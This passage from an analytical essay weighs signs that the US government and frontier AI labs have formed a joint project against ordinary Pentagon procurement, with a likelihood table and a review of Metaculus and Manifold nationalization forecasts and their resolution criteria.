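Ordinary procurement, which is growing fast, is the main rival explanation for these signs. The Pentagon's chief digital officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September that up to two million people a week were using its AI platform, GenAI.mil, compared with about 80,000 who used AI across the department before. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* also quotes him as wanting to "harness" the companies' commercial lead. Purchasing on that scale requires clearances, classified servers and company engineers on military sites, even without a joint project.

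The table ranks the signs by how much more likely each is under a joint project than under ordinary procurement. The factors are rough judgements, and their order is more reliable than their exact values.

| Sign | Rough factor | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of researchers from rival companies move to one guarded site | 50 or more | No public evidence |
| Congress pays billions for training one government model | 20 | No public evidence; Congress refused much less for Genesis |
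| Several developers stop releasing models and publishing results at once | 10 | The reverse: two published their loss records |
| The government alone uses a developer's best model for many months | 5 | No public evidence |
| The government builds a high-security AI data centre | 3 | Trump ordered a roadmap, but no facility is public |
| Officials decide who may use a new model | 1.5 | Happened in summer 2026 |
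| Companies get clearances, classified contracts and former officials | About 1 | Common |

The strongest sign of a joint project is OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers working in the same building, because a government that was only buying their models wouldn't need that. The next strongest is government funding beyond payment for using a model, which a government could make like any other customer. Government approval over releases is a weak sign because regulators want it too.

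The strongest signs also come late. Scientists began moving to Los Alamos in the spring of 1943, more than a year after Roosevelt approved the bomb project. An observer who waited for that sign would have missed the project in 1942, when the Army took it over and bought its main site. Earlier warning requires watching weaker signs and accepting more false alarms.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters have mostly been asked about nationalization, which overlaps only partly with a joint project. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) asks about control of any American AI "company or project" before 2029. In November 2025, the forecast from 82 forecasters was 20%. On Manifold, which mostly uses play money, *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* resolves to "Yes" if the federal government "assumes ownership or control of a major artificial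 intelligence (AI) laboratory" before 1 January 2029. It stood at 23% in September 2025.

Another Manifold question, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, sets much more detailed conditions and runs to 1 January 2030. In June 2025 traders gave a 47% chance of "hard nationalization" of at least one frontier company and 78% of "soft nationalization". The hard version requires the government either to acquire "majority ownership and voting rights" or to exercise "comprehensive control". Control could mean, for example, that most of these hold:

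- All staff become federal employees with security clearances.
- The government appoints or approves executives.
- The company's research is classified and belongs to the government.
- The government is the only legal distributor of the company's products.

The 47% figure is twice the other market's, a gap too large to come from one extra year alone. Part of the reason is that the definition of a frontier company includes firms well below the leading ones, with thresholds such as $10 million in training costs. Traders gave an unnamed "other" firm a 39% chance of hard nationalization, higher than any of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. Trading was also thin, at about 8,000 units of play money.

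All these prices predate the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic and the release of Mythos, so they reflect opinion in 2025. The conditions for soft nationalization can still be compared with what has happened since. To qualify, a company must meet at least one condition in two of three categories.

| Category | Conditions that count, among others | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight; two voting board seats; federal approval of executives | None known at a frontier developer |
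| Operations | Licences for large training runs; government approval for any foreign customer; compulsory clearances for some researchers | Anthropic arguably met the foreign-customer condition for 18 days in June |
| Finance | Shares with veto rights; more than 25% of the votes; compulsory profit-sharing | None known at a frontier developer |

OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake would have been too small to meet the financial condition's size requirement, but Sanders's bill would meet it. The SAFE AI Act could satisfy the other two categories by putting government evaluators inside companies and letting regulators limit training. The market could then resolve to "Yes" because of a safety law, even though the government had neither bought a company nor helped build a model. A classified laboratory that trained its own frontier model with borrowed researchers would be a joint project, but both Manifold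 questions would probably still resolve to "No".
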